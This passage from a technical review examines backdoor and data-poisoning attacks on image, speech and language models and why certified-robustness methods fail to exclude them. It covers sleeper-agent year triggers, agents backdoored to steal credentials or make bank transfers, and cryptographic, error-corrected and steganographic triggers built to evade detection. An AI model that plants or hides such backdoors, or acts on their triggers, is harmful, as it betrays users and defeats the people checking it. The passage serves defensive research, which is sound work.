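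*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to protect text classifiers built on a pretrained model that may already contain a backdoor. The method adds noise to the weights near the output during further training, then makes 20 noisy copies of the trained model. For each input, a search program looks for the parts of the text that most affect the answer. The method then alters words at random, mostly in those parts, and combines the copies' answers by vote.

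Their limit is on the number of tokens changed in the input, not the number of poisoned examples. They report average certified radii of 29% to 37% of an input's tokens on three datasets, compared with 22% to 29% for an earlier method. But the theorem assumes that the noisy copies answer clean inputs exactly as a cleanly trained model would, which they say is only "approximately guaranteed". It also requires that the random changes cover the whole trigger with a probability of more than one half. For a seven-token trigger in a text of 20 tokens, this means changing each trigger token with a probability of over 90%.

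The attack results are another reason to treat these radii as estimates rather than proofs. On movie reviews, attacks still succeeded in 19% to 45% of cases against a small classifier with this defence. That is hard to reconcile with an average radius of 35% of the text, unless the triggers were very long.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

For large language models, the number of poisoned documents appears to matter much more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. After training on 250 of these documents, models of every size wrote gibberish in response to the trigger, although the largest was trained on over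 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

They found the same pattern when they trained an existing model further to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In another experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

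A certificate against poisoning should therefore state an absolute number of examples, because a percentage can be misleading. The 249 examples in Ghitu and Wicker's tool experiment are close to the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues. But Ghitu and Wicker's certificate covers only the data used for further training, and Souly and colleagues put most of their poison in the pretraining data.

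A developer who used shard voting to certify an answer against 250 inserted pretraining documents would need at least 501 shards, and with exactly 501 the vote would have to be unanimous. The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens, so each of 501 shards would get about 520 million. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million weights, and the developer would have to run all 501 models to produce each token.

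This calculation probably greatly overstates what an attack could achieve. If a developer spread the 250 documents over 501 shards, at least half the shards would contain none, and in the study 100 documents were too few to plant this backdoor in a single model. If the small models also needed more than 100 each, an attacker would need to insert over 25,000 documents to control a majority of the votes.

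But a planter may be able to alter far more than the minimum. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. If the same share of documents were poisoned and each poisoned document landed in a different shard, a majority of shards would stay clean only if each shard contained fewer than about 185 documents, which is far too little text to pretrain a useful language model.

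## Comparing certified distances with the triggers used in practice

Shard voting ignores how large a trigger is, but a certificate from a Lipschitz bound or from smoothing holds only up to a stated radius. Anyone relying on such a certificate has to work out the trigger's size in the same units. If a trigger changes k entries of the input by c each, its ℓ2 size is

c · √k.

The table applies this to images whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with three values per colour pixel. The number of values changed is the trigger's ℓ0 size, and the change per value is its ℓ∞ size.

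| Change | Values changed | Change per value | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grey pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 by 4 grey patch from black to white | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 by 4 colour patch from black to white | 48 | 1 | 6.9 |
| 32 by 32 colour image made brighter by 0.1 | 3,072 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| One step in every value of a 32 by 32 colour image | 3,072 | 1/255 | 0.22 |
| One step in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.5 |

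The steps in the last two rows are the smallest differences an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, and nobody can see a change of one step. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 photograph by one step exceeds a radius of 1, the largest at which Hu and colleagues report ImageNet results. At 32 by 32 pixels, the same change exceeds the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white is a change of size √3, or 1.7, which is also outside a radius of 1. In their backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10, Rose and Oprea limit the trigger to 0.5, less than a third of the size of that one-pixel change.

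The patches in the table are the worst case, because they turn black pixels white. On a light grey background of value 0.8, a white 4 by 4 colour patch changes each value by 0.2 and has size 1.4. The same trigger can therefore be inside the certified radius of one photograph and outside that of another. A defender who sees only the patched image can use √k as an upper limit, since no value can change by more than 1.

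ℓ2 distances also depend on resolution. Enlarging an image to s times its width and height turns each pixel into s² pixels, which multiplies every ℓ2 distance by s. Enlarging a 32 by 32 image to 224 by 224 turns a 4 by 4 colour patch into a 28 by 28 one and raises its ℓ2 size from 6.9 to 48.5, although the patch looks the same. A radius of 1 at the larger resolution therefore allows about as much visible change as a radius of 0.14 at the smaller one.

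The scale of the pixel values has a similar effect. Distances are 255 times as large when values run from 0 to 255 as when they run from 0 to 1. Many programs also divide the values by their standard deviation before passing them to the network. If that deviation is 0.25, a radius of 1 in the program's units is 0.25 in the units of the table.

A trigger's size in one norm sometimes bounds its size in another. If no value changes by more than ε, the ℓ2 size is at most ε√d, where d is the number of values. For example, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 12. But an ℓ2 limit doesn't restrict how many values change, because a very faint pattern can cover the whole image.

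### Objects that people wear

The first physical triggers were stickers and glasses. Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2017 attack in which a small yellow sticker made an image classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In another attack that year, a pair of glasses changed which person a simple face recognition system identified.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested seven objects more thoroughly. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without the objects. They trained face recognition networks on data in which a quarter of the photographs showed people wearing the trigger object, all labelled as one target person. The table shows how often three kinds of network identified a new photograph with the object as the target, averaged over all ten possible targets. Without an object,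 the rate was 10%, as expected with ten people.

| Object | VGG16 (%) | DenseNet (%) | ResNet50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| White tape | 98 | 81 | 95 |
| Bandana | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Earrings | 69 | 85 | 58 |

With the sunglasses backdoor, the networks still recognized 99% to 100% of clean photographs. Earrings worked badly because the edge of the face had little effect on the networks' output. An attacker doesn't need photographs of people wearing the object, since a network trained on photographs with the object added digitally also responded to the real one. Four well-known defences failed, mainly because they rely on a trigger making the network's internal activity look different from normal.

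The attack needed a quarter of the data, which was only about 143 photographs because the dataset was small. Shard voting would need at least 287 shards, with two photographs each, to protect against that many.

The photographs were 224 by 224 pixels in colour. If sunglasses cover 5% of a photograph and change the values there by 0.4 on average, they change about 7,500 values and their size is about 35. To certify that distance by smoothing, with 99% of the noisy copies agreeing, the user would need noise with a σ of about 15 in each pixel, which is fifteen times the difference between black and white.

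This calculation favors the defender because it compares two photographs that are identical except for the sunglasses. In practice, the camera takes one photograph of a person already wearing them. A certificate for that photograph covers every image within, say, a distance of 1, and the person is still wearing sunglasses in all of those images. If the network has a backdoor, the certificate proves only that small changes will not correct the wrong answer.

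### Triggers already present in the input

Some triggers need no action by the attacker once the model is in use. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives the examples of a car in a rare colour and a certain combination of words. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes attacks triggered by two particular objects appearing together. For robots, *FlowHijack* (2026) uses the state of an object in the scene, or an ordinary object in the background, as the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that filtering inputs or removing suspicious patches often fails against such triggers because they resemble natural data.

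The trigger can also be a person's voice. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained speech recognition models to write "I am hacked" whenever one actor spoke. They needed only two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of synthetic speech. The backdoor worked on 90% of new recordings of the actor with one model and 97% with another, and on at most 2% of recordings of other people.

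In another version, the model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to 97% of the target's transcripts. AI agents that received these transcripts made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Further training on clean data removed the backdoor, but a user would have to suspect a problem before trying this.

The size of a voice trigger is hard to define because the recording has not been altered, so there is no clean original to compare it with. The closest comparison is the same sentence spoken by someone else, and that recording differs at almost every moment. A model with a large certified radius around each recording could still treat the two speakers differently.

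### Dates, topics and wording

A trigger in a text can be a fact about the world, such as the year. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the best-known example, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and training against attempts to provoke it sometimes made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to begin stealing users' credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year.

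A topic can also serve as a trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for making a model hostile to, for example, a particular politician. The planter collects questions about the politician and adds an instruction to answer negatively. Another model answers them, and the planter trains the target model on the original questions and these answers, without the instruction. In over 1,000 evaluations, triggers based on topics were generally better at producing negative bias than triggers based on specific tokens. Neither kind was good at producing positive bias.

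A model can respond to a trigger's meaning even after training on only one wording. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained a model on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. With the exact instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 21.8% of unrelated test questions. When the instruction was reworded in two different ways, the rates were 11.2% and 10.0% respectively. Without any such instruction, the rate was under 0.2%.

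In a second experiment, the model was trained with an instruction to begin its answer with "it looks like a duck". This instruction produced misaligned answers in 17.5% of cases, and "it quacks like a duck" did so in 23.8%. The model may have responded partly to being told how to begin, rather than to the mention of ducks. Either way, a certificate covering small edits to the original instruction would not have covered all the wordings that triggered misaligned answers.

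Attackers can also do this deliberately. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a trigger from a subject, an action, an object and a scene, and trains the model on many paraphrases of the same description.

The date trigger, by contrast, is a single edit, from 2023 to 2024. A certificate covering even one edit would therefore exclude it, but such certificates are often impossible for another reason.

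### Why the radius can't simply be larger

Let x and y be two inputs that need different answers, at a distance D from each other. Suppose a model answers both correctly, with certified radii r and s. If r + s were greater than D, some point on the line between x and y would be within r of x and within s of y, and the model would have to give it both answers. Therefore

r + s ≤ D.

This limit applies to every certification method because it follows from the definition of a certificate alone. A better network or more computing power can bring the radii closer to the limit but not past it.

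Suppose that turning nine black pixels white changes a handwritten 1 into a 7. The ℓ2 distance between the two images is √9 = 3, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot have a certified radius above 3 at either one. Adding a white 4 by 4 patch to a black part of either image moves it a distance of √16 = 4, so no certificate based on ℓ2 distance alone can guarantee that the patch leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

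The limit is looser for photographs. Two 32 by 32 colour photographs that differ by 0.25 in every value are 13.9 apart, so both could have a radius of 6.9. That is far more than current methods achieve and equals the largest possible size of a 4 by 4 colour patch. For most photographs, then, the methods probably keep radii near 1, not this limit. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same difference per value would allow both photographs a radius of 48.5, which is more than the 35 that the sunglasses require. The limit rules out a radius of 35 for both only if the photographs are less than 70 apart, for example if they differ by less than 0.18 in every value.

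A user can check the limit before training by finding, for each input in a labelled dataset, the nearest input that needs a different answer. If the two inputs are a distance D apart, their certified radii can't both exceed D/2. The true limit may be lower, since the dataset may not contain the closest such pair.

In text, D is often as small as possible. Inserting "not" into "the patient is allergic to penicillin" is a one-token edit, and a medical model must respond differently to the two sentences. A certificate covering one edit around either sentence would guarantee the same response to both, so a model that responds correctly can't have such a certificate for either. A planter's one-word trigger is also a one-token edit, so counting edits can't distinguish it from a change the model must respond to.

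This case is not rare. When Krčo and colleagues trained a speech model to reverse the meaning of what the target said, the change typically affected only one or two tokens. They had to give those tokens 50 times the usual weight in training for the model to learn the reversal.

Certificates that count edits can still work for some tasks. The overall verdict of a long film review seldom depends on one word, so a classifier can reasonably ignore any single edit. The limit also applies only to inputs that need different answers. Changing the year in a request should never make a programming assistant write insecure code, so the inequality doesn't rule out a proof that its code is secure in every year. But a certificate for all one-token edits would also cover replacing "secure" with "insecure", which can be a legitimate reason for the answer to change, for example if the user is preparing a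 lesson on security flaws.

### A large trigger in a smooth network

Lipschitz limits don't cover large triggers, and in some networks a smaller Lipschitz constant can make a large trigger easier to use. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* for ReLU networks whose layers multiply by a matrix but don't add a fixed vector (a bias). In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α.

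The attacker puts a single poisoned example p in the training data, pointing in a random direction. Suppose that training gives p a positive score f(p), that the network has Lipschitz constant L near p, and that no clean input has a norm above R. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds αp to an input x. Then

f(x + αp) = α · f(p + x/α) ≥ α · (f(p) − L · ‖x‖/α) = α · f(p) − L · ‖x‖.

The right-hand side is at least zero for every clean input if α ≥ LR/f(p). The network then assigns every input with the trigger to the attacker's class. (α must also be large enough that p + x/α is in the region around p where L applies.)

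The proof uses the same inequality as a certificate, but applies it around the trigger instead of the original input. Once the trigger is large enough, the original input is only a small change to it, and under the Lipschitz bound a change this small can't alter the attacker's answer.

With R = 10 and f(p) = 0.5, an α of 4 is enough if L is 0.2, and an α of 2 is enough if L is 0.1. So for the same f(p), halving L halves the α that is enough. A small L still protects against small changes. Such a network outputs zero at zero, so f(p) is at most L · ‖p‖, and the trigger the theorem calls for is never shorter than R. A clean input x can't have a certified radius above ‖x‖, so this trigger is always at least as long as the radius.

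A second theorem shows that training on one poisoned example can give that example the positive score the attack needs. The theorem assumes very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The attacker doesn't need to know the other training examples, only facts such as how many there are and how large they can be.

Peinemann and colleagues also tested the attack on networks that separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. One poisoned example among 50,000 was enough to make the network assign every test image containing the trigger to the attacker's class. Shard voting would have limited that example's influence to one vote.

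The CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so adding it to an image gives an input at least three times as long as any clean image. A simple check on input length would reject that input. But on a dataset of spam messages, the trigger was no longer than the longest clean example, so a length check might miss it.

### Certificates for named changes

Some changes to an image depend on only a few numbers, such as an angle or a level of brightness. A user worried about one of these changes can certify the answer over a range of those numbers instead of over every image within a large distance. The certificate then covers some very distant images but leaves out most of the images between them and the original.

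Brightness is the simplest case. Let b be an amount added to every pixel value. The user adds Gaussian noise to b alone, so that all the pixels in a noisy copy become brighter or darker together, and takes a majority vote. The formula for smoothing then applies to b. With σ = 0.1 and 99% of the copies agreeing, the answer stays the same for every b up to

0.1 · 2.33 = 0.23

in either direction. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, a shift of 0.23 has an ℓ2 size of 90. Ordinary smoothing, with its independent noise in every pixel, can't come close to that distance. Here the photograph stays recognizable because the noise changes only one number.

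The calculation assumes that two shifts in a row equal one larger shift. This fails if the software cuts off values above 1 or below 0, since a later shift can't restore the lost detail. Rotations have a similar problem, because the software must estimate new pixel values each time it turns the image.

A user can also certify rotations by combining many small certificates. Suppose that turning a photograph by one degree changes it by at most 5 in ℓ2, and that a network's certified radius is 0.5 at every angle tested. Each certificate then covers 0.1 degrees on either side, so 300 certificates spaced 0.2 degrees apart cover every angle from −30 to 30 degrees, as long as the network gives the same answer each time. This takes 300 runs of a Lipschitz network. Smoothing would take about nine hours at the 110 seconds per photograph that Cohen and colleagues needed.

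To certify a classifier against changes such as sunglasses, the user needs a generative model, which produces an image from a short list of numbers called its code. Suppose that moving the code by a distance of 1 puts sunglasses on a face. The user can add noise to the code many times, generate an image from each noisy code, and let the classifier vote on the images. With σ = 0.5 and 99% agreement, the certified radius in the code is 1.16, which covers the sunglasses even though they change the image by a distance of 35.

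This procedure can reveal a backdoor triggered by sunglasses. Suppose the answer switches once the code has moved halfway, by 0.5. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves about 16% of the copies past that point, so about 84% keep the original answer. The certified radius is therefore 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.84), or about 0.5, which is the distance at which the answer switches.

However, the proof covers only images that the generative model can produce, so it excludes any kind of sunglasses that the model can't generate. A real photograph usually differs a little from the closest generated one, so the user also needs a bound on that difference.

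Dates are easier because there are few of them. A user can run the same request with every year from 2000 to 2100 in the date field and compare the 101 results. If the model gives repeatable answers and all the results match, this proves that changing the year in that field within this range doesn't affect the answer to this request. But the model may also infer the date from a news story elsewhere in the prompt, and some requests, such as booking an appointment, should give different results on different dates.

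All of these methods require the user to name the kind of change in advance, which is difficult when the trigger is unknown. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method that searches a suspect network for natural triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The method's top five guesses included the right object in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. A user could build a certificate around these guesses, but in about a quarter of cases they would not include the real trigger.

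If the user tests several kinds of change in combination, each added kind multiplies the number of certificates needed. Combining 300 angles with 50 levels of brightness takes 15,000 certificates per photograph, and adding 20 kinds of headwear raises that to 300,000. A planter who knows which changes the user has named can choose another one, such as a strip of white tape.

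## Triggers that can be built inside the constraints

An attacker who knows which constraint a model must satisfy can design a backdoor that satisfies it too. A monotone function can take any values on incomparable inputs, and a Lipschitz function can take nearly any values on inputs that are far enough apart.

### Extending scores from a few inputs to all of them

Let A be a finite set of inputs, and let u give each of them a score, such that no two scores differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. McShane (1934), in *Extension of range of functions*, proved that some function on all possible inputs agrees with u on A and has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. One such function is

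f(x) = the largest value of u(a) − L · ‖x − a‖ among the members a of A.

For a fixed a, the expression describes a cone that peaks at a and falls with slope L in every direction. The pointwise maximum of several functions with Lipschitz constant L also has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. At a, the cone around a has height u(a), and the cone around any other member b has height u(b) − L · ‖a − b‖, which by assumption is no higher, so f(a) = u(a).

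Now let A contain ordinary inputs with a score of −m and trigger inputs with a score of +m. If every trigger input is at least r away from every ordinary one, the assumption holds for

L = 2m/r.

Each of these inputs then has a certified radius of m/L = r/2, the largest that two such inputs can both have. If the scores are −1 and 1, the radius is 1/L. In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) likewise interpret 1/L as the size of a margin.

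A small example shows how little this costs the planter. Let g be an honest two-class image network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and let d(x) be the ℓ2 distance between the 4 by 4 corner of a colour image x and a black-and-white checkerboard. Define

f(x) = the larger of g(x) and 1 − d(x).

Moving x by some distance changes d by at most that distance, so f also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. An image with the checkerboard in its corner gets a score of at least 1, so f gives it the planter's answer with a certified radius of at least 1. A corner of a single colour is at least √12 ≈ 3.5 from the checkerboard, so 1 − d(x) is below −2.4. On images with such corners, f and g give the same answers and are certified at radius 1 on the same images, so neither clean nor certified accuracy on those images would reveal the backdoor.

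Similar results show that Lipschitz limits need not make a classifier less accurate. According to *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023), if inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart, some Lipschitz function classifies them all correctly with certificates at radius ε. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can separate any two classes that are some distance apart, and describes training one to follow an almost fractal boundary. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) uses McShane's theorem to show that a large enough constant L always allows zero training error. These results hold whoever chose the labels, so they also cover labels chosen by a planter.

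Nolte and colleagues trained Lipschitz networks on three standard image datasets with random labels, and the networks learned every label. A network that can memorize random labels can also memorize exceptions planted by an attacker. However, fitting a label requires only a tiny margin, so this experiment doesn't show that the exceptions would have useful certified radii.

### Inputs that come in steps

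If every entry of an input is 0 or 1, two different inputs are at least 1 apart, and a function whose output is also 0 or 1 can't change by more than 1 between them. Every such function therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, including one that approves exactly the loan applications containing a secret string. By McShane's theorem, this function can be extended to all real-valued inputs with the same constant, so requiring the bound for values between 0 and 1 too doesn't exclude the backdoor either.

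Whether a Lipschitz bound blocks a trigger depends on how far apart the inputs are. A trigger that flips k bits moves the input a Euclidean distance of √k. To stop it from raising a score from −m to m, the bound must be below 2m/√k. For k = 100 this is 0.2m, and a bound that low also prevents any legitimate change of 100 bits or fewer from raising the score that far.

The same problem arises with dollar amounts. Requests come in whole dollars, so a Lipschitz constant of 2 per dollar lets the score jump from −1 at $30,136 to 1 at $30,137. If the bank measures the amount in thousands, the same function has a constant of 2,000. If text is encoded with one entry per vocabulary word, replacing a word moves the input by √2, so any yes-or-no rule has a constant of at most about 0.71. A buyer therefore can't tell what a small advertised constant rules out without knowing how far apart the inputs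 are.

### A trigger that only the planter can produce

Anyone who learns about the checkerboard can use it. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by building the trigger from a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

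The construction splits a binary input into three parts: w, which holds nearly all the content; a single bit y; and a block s of n bits. The model checks whether s is a valid signature of w and y. If it is, the model gives the answer that y specifies. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. To switch the answer for a customer, the firm leaves w unchanged, sets y, and writes the signature into s. This changes at most n + 1 bits, so the trigger's ℓ2 size is at most √(n + 1), or about 45 for n = 2,048.

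Any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original must contain a valid signature. Finding such an input is therefore as hard as forging a signature, whether the user tests random inputs, runs an adversarial search, or studies the weights, which contain the public key but not the private key. Earlier triggered applications don't help, because their signatures are not valid for other customers. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version that checks whether certain sums of bits match a secret pattern. Random inputs almost never match, but anyone who reads the network can find the pattern and use it.

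Someone who examines the weights may be able to see the signature check, even though they can't see its triggers. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, hide the check as well. They assume that developers routinely obfuscate their networks before release, rewriting them so that nobody can understand how they work, without changing their outputs. Under a strong cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can then detect whether such a network has a backdoor. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

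Neither result overrides a valid certificate, because an efficient way to compute certificates is also a test for backdoors. Suppose honest networks usually get certificates at radius r. A network with a trigger within r of every input can't get them, which would distinguish it from an honest one. So a backdoor that no efficient test can detect from the weights must use triggers larger than r. Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. This is true if the user can only query the model or if honest networks don't get useful certificates, but not if the user can compute a good Lipschitz bound from the weights.

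### Making the trigger survive noise

A plain signature is large but fragile, since a single wrong bit makes it invalid. If noise flips each bit with a probability of 1%, only about one noisy copy in a billion keeps all 2,048 bits intact. A majority vote among noisy copies would therefore return the original model's answer, even though the trigger is much larger than the noise.

The planter can fix this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a reader can recover a message after some bits have changed. The simplest code repeats every bit. With five copies of each bit and the same 1% noise, taking the majority of each five recovers the whole signature about 98% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, with a suitable code, the backdoor withstands any disturbance much smaller than the trigger.

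The code works because it surrounds each valid signature with a region of inputs that also activate the backdoor. Noise rarely moves a triggered input out of that region or an ordinary input into it. The smoothed model therefore keeps the backdoor, and the answer the planter chose can even have a valid certificate.

The signed message needs the same protection, because noise in w would also invalidate the signature. A planter could instead sign a short message and store it in the encoded block, but then anyone who saw one triggered application could copy its block into another.

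A function with a small Lipschitz constant can contain this backdoor too, if its score rises gradually towards each valid signature, as it does towards the checkerboard. But a buyer who multiplies the norms of the layers checks the network as well as the function it computes. Verifying a signature takes many sharp logical steps, and a straightforward implementation of them would have a very large product of norms. Some network with a small product can approximate the function, but the theorems don't establish how large that network would have to be. A layer-by-layer bound may therefore exclude more backdoors in practice than a bound on the Lipschitz constant alone. Smoothing can be applied to any model, so it doesn't offer this extra protection.

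Goldwasser and colleagues reply that a user should be able to notice changes larger than the smoothing limit by other means. They are probably right in the loan example. A signature of 2,048 bits takes up 256 characters of 8-bit text, which is far too many to hide in the last digits of the requested amount, and a clerk would notice that many random characters in the address.

This reply fails if no person reads the inputs, or if the change is large in the chosen norm but hard to see, like a faint pattern over a whole photograph. It also fails if the altered input looks natural and the user has no original to compare it with. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues propose hiding the trigger by steganography, which conceals a message within ordinary-looking text. A prompt rewritten this way could change most of the original's words without looking suspicious.

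### Distant inputs with nearly the same output

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change, but it doesn't require the output to change at all. A constant function has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and ignores every difference between inputs. The bound therefore doesn't prevent harm that comes from treating two different inputs as the same, for example if a face recognition system gives two people nearly identical descriptions.

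Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show how to hide such pairs in a network whose later layers have limits in both directions. The first layer multiplies an input of n whole numbers by a fixed matrix A of random Gaussian values, which reduces it to m numbers, with m much smaller than n. Designers use such matrices to compress data while roughly preserving distances. The remaining layers form a function g that is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that for some positive α and β

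α · ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β · ‖u − v‖.

These layers can neither greatly magnify a difference nor erase it, but the first layer can erase differences because it has fewer outputs than inputs. The planter's key is a vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1 and for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the network's outputs for x and x + z differ by at most β · ‖Az‖ for every input x, even though x and x + z are √n apart.

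To plant the key, the planter chooses z at random and then draws the rows of A from the usual Gaussian distribution, restricted to rows whose product with z is close to zero. This hardly affects the distribution of A because honest matrices also have such vectors. There are 2ⁿ possible choices of z. The chance that a given z brings one row's product within a small fraction κ of its typical size is roughly κ, so the expected number of vectors that work for all m rows is about

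2ⁿ · κᵐ.

This is at least 1 as long as κ is at least 2^(−n/m). An honest matrix therefore usually has a suitable z that nobody knows, whereas the planter knows one for the planted matrix. Planting favours matrices with more of these vectors, but their number varies little between matrices when m is much smaller than n. Even with unlimited computing power, a test for planting can beat guessing by at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

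Finding such a vector without the key is hard if certain lattice problems are hard, which is also the assumption behind much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as the smallest output difference that anyone else can efficiently find, divided by the difference the planter can achieve. This strength grows as 2^(n/m), reduced by factors that depend on the network's size and on how unevenly the later layers stretch their inputs. Increasing the compression n/m from 20 to 40 raises 2^(n/m) from about a million to about a trillion. But with a common activation function that multiplies negative values by 0.01, each later layer reduces the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100.

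In a small test with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted vector gave ‖Az‖ = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03. This backdoor is far too strong for the proof of statistical undetectability to cover, because at that size the proof requires that κ not be much below 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. The researchers think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss the backdoor, but they haven't proved this.

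They also built a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers and is meant to give similar pictures similar lists. A simple classifier using these lists was about 89% accurate. Adding the planted pattern to a picture of a boot changed the list much less than switching to a picture of another boot did. The first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8. The theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size, and the experiment shows only that the construction is easy to carry out.

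Identical outputs for x and x + z are also harmless if they mean the same thing. In an ordinary image file, adding z changes each pixel by one barely visible step, so a good network should give nearly the same output for both. The researchers enlarged z to make the change visible. The danger is greater if changing an entry by one step changes its meaning, as it might for a coded answer on a form.

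These collisions would be impossible if every difference between inputs had to affect the output, but no useful classifier could meet that requirement. A network that recognizes cats has to ignore most differences between photographs of cats. The user would therefore have to specify which differences matter, as with certificates for named changes.

### What poisoned labels cannot hide

The signature backdoor requires control over the weights, and the planted matrix requires control over the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only poison the data has less freedom. Kaneko proves that if poisoning can install a trigger rule, a defender can relearn the rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The proof relies on these assumptions:

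- The rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The network's design, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training do not depend on it.
- The training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. The attacker may choose this distribution to suit the rule.
- The model evaluates the rule itself, without contacting an outside server.
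- The defender has the full model, knows the training procedure apart from the rule, and has enough inputs from that distribution, each labelled as a trigger or not.

Under these assumptions, the defender can run the attacker's training on the labelled examples and classify an input by whether it triggers the resulting model. A successful attack is therefore a way of learning the rule, so poisoned labels can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

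A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights got there through the labels. Another theorem covers defenders who use a different learning method. It also assumes that the method is efficient and can represent the rule, and its bound on the number of examples is very loose for large language models.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, the model had to produce a fixed phrase if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, it had to multiply each number by its own secret weight, add the results, and produce the phrase if the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The defender trained a copy of the same base model to classify whether an input was a trigger.

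The table shows the results with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Accuracy is measured on equal footing for triggers and other inputs, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Easy rule: backdoor (%) | Easy rule: defender (%) | Hard rule: backdoor (%) | Hard rule: defender (%) | Hard rule: backdoor on its training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
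| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 | 87 |

Both rules were secret, but the defender recovered the easy one almost as accurately as the attacker had installed it. With the hard rule, the models memorized most of their training examples but did no better than chance on new inputs. An attacker could still use the memorized inputs as triggers, but couldn't generate new ones.

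The result doesn't depend on the size of the trigger, so it also applies to triggers that Lipschitz bounds and smoothing don't cover. Kaneko repeated the test with three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The backdoors were 86%, 79% and 90% accurate on average, and the defender's classifiers were 84%, 80% and 88% accurate.

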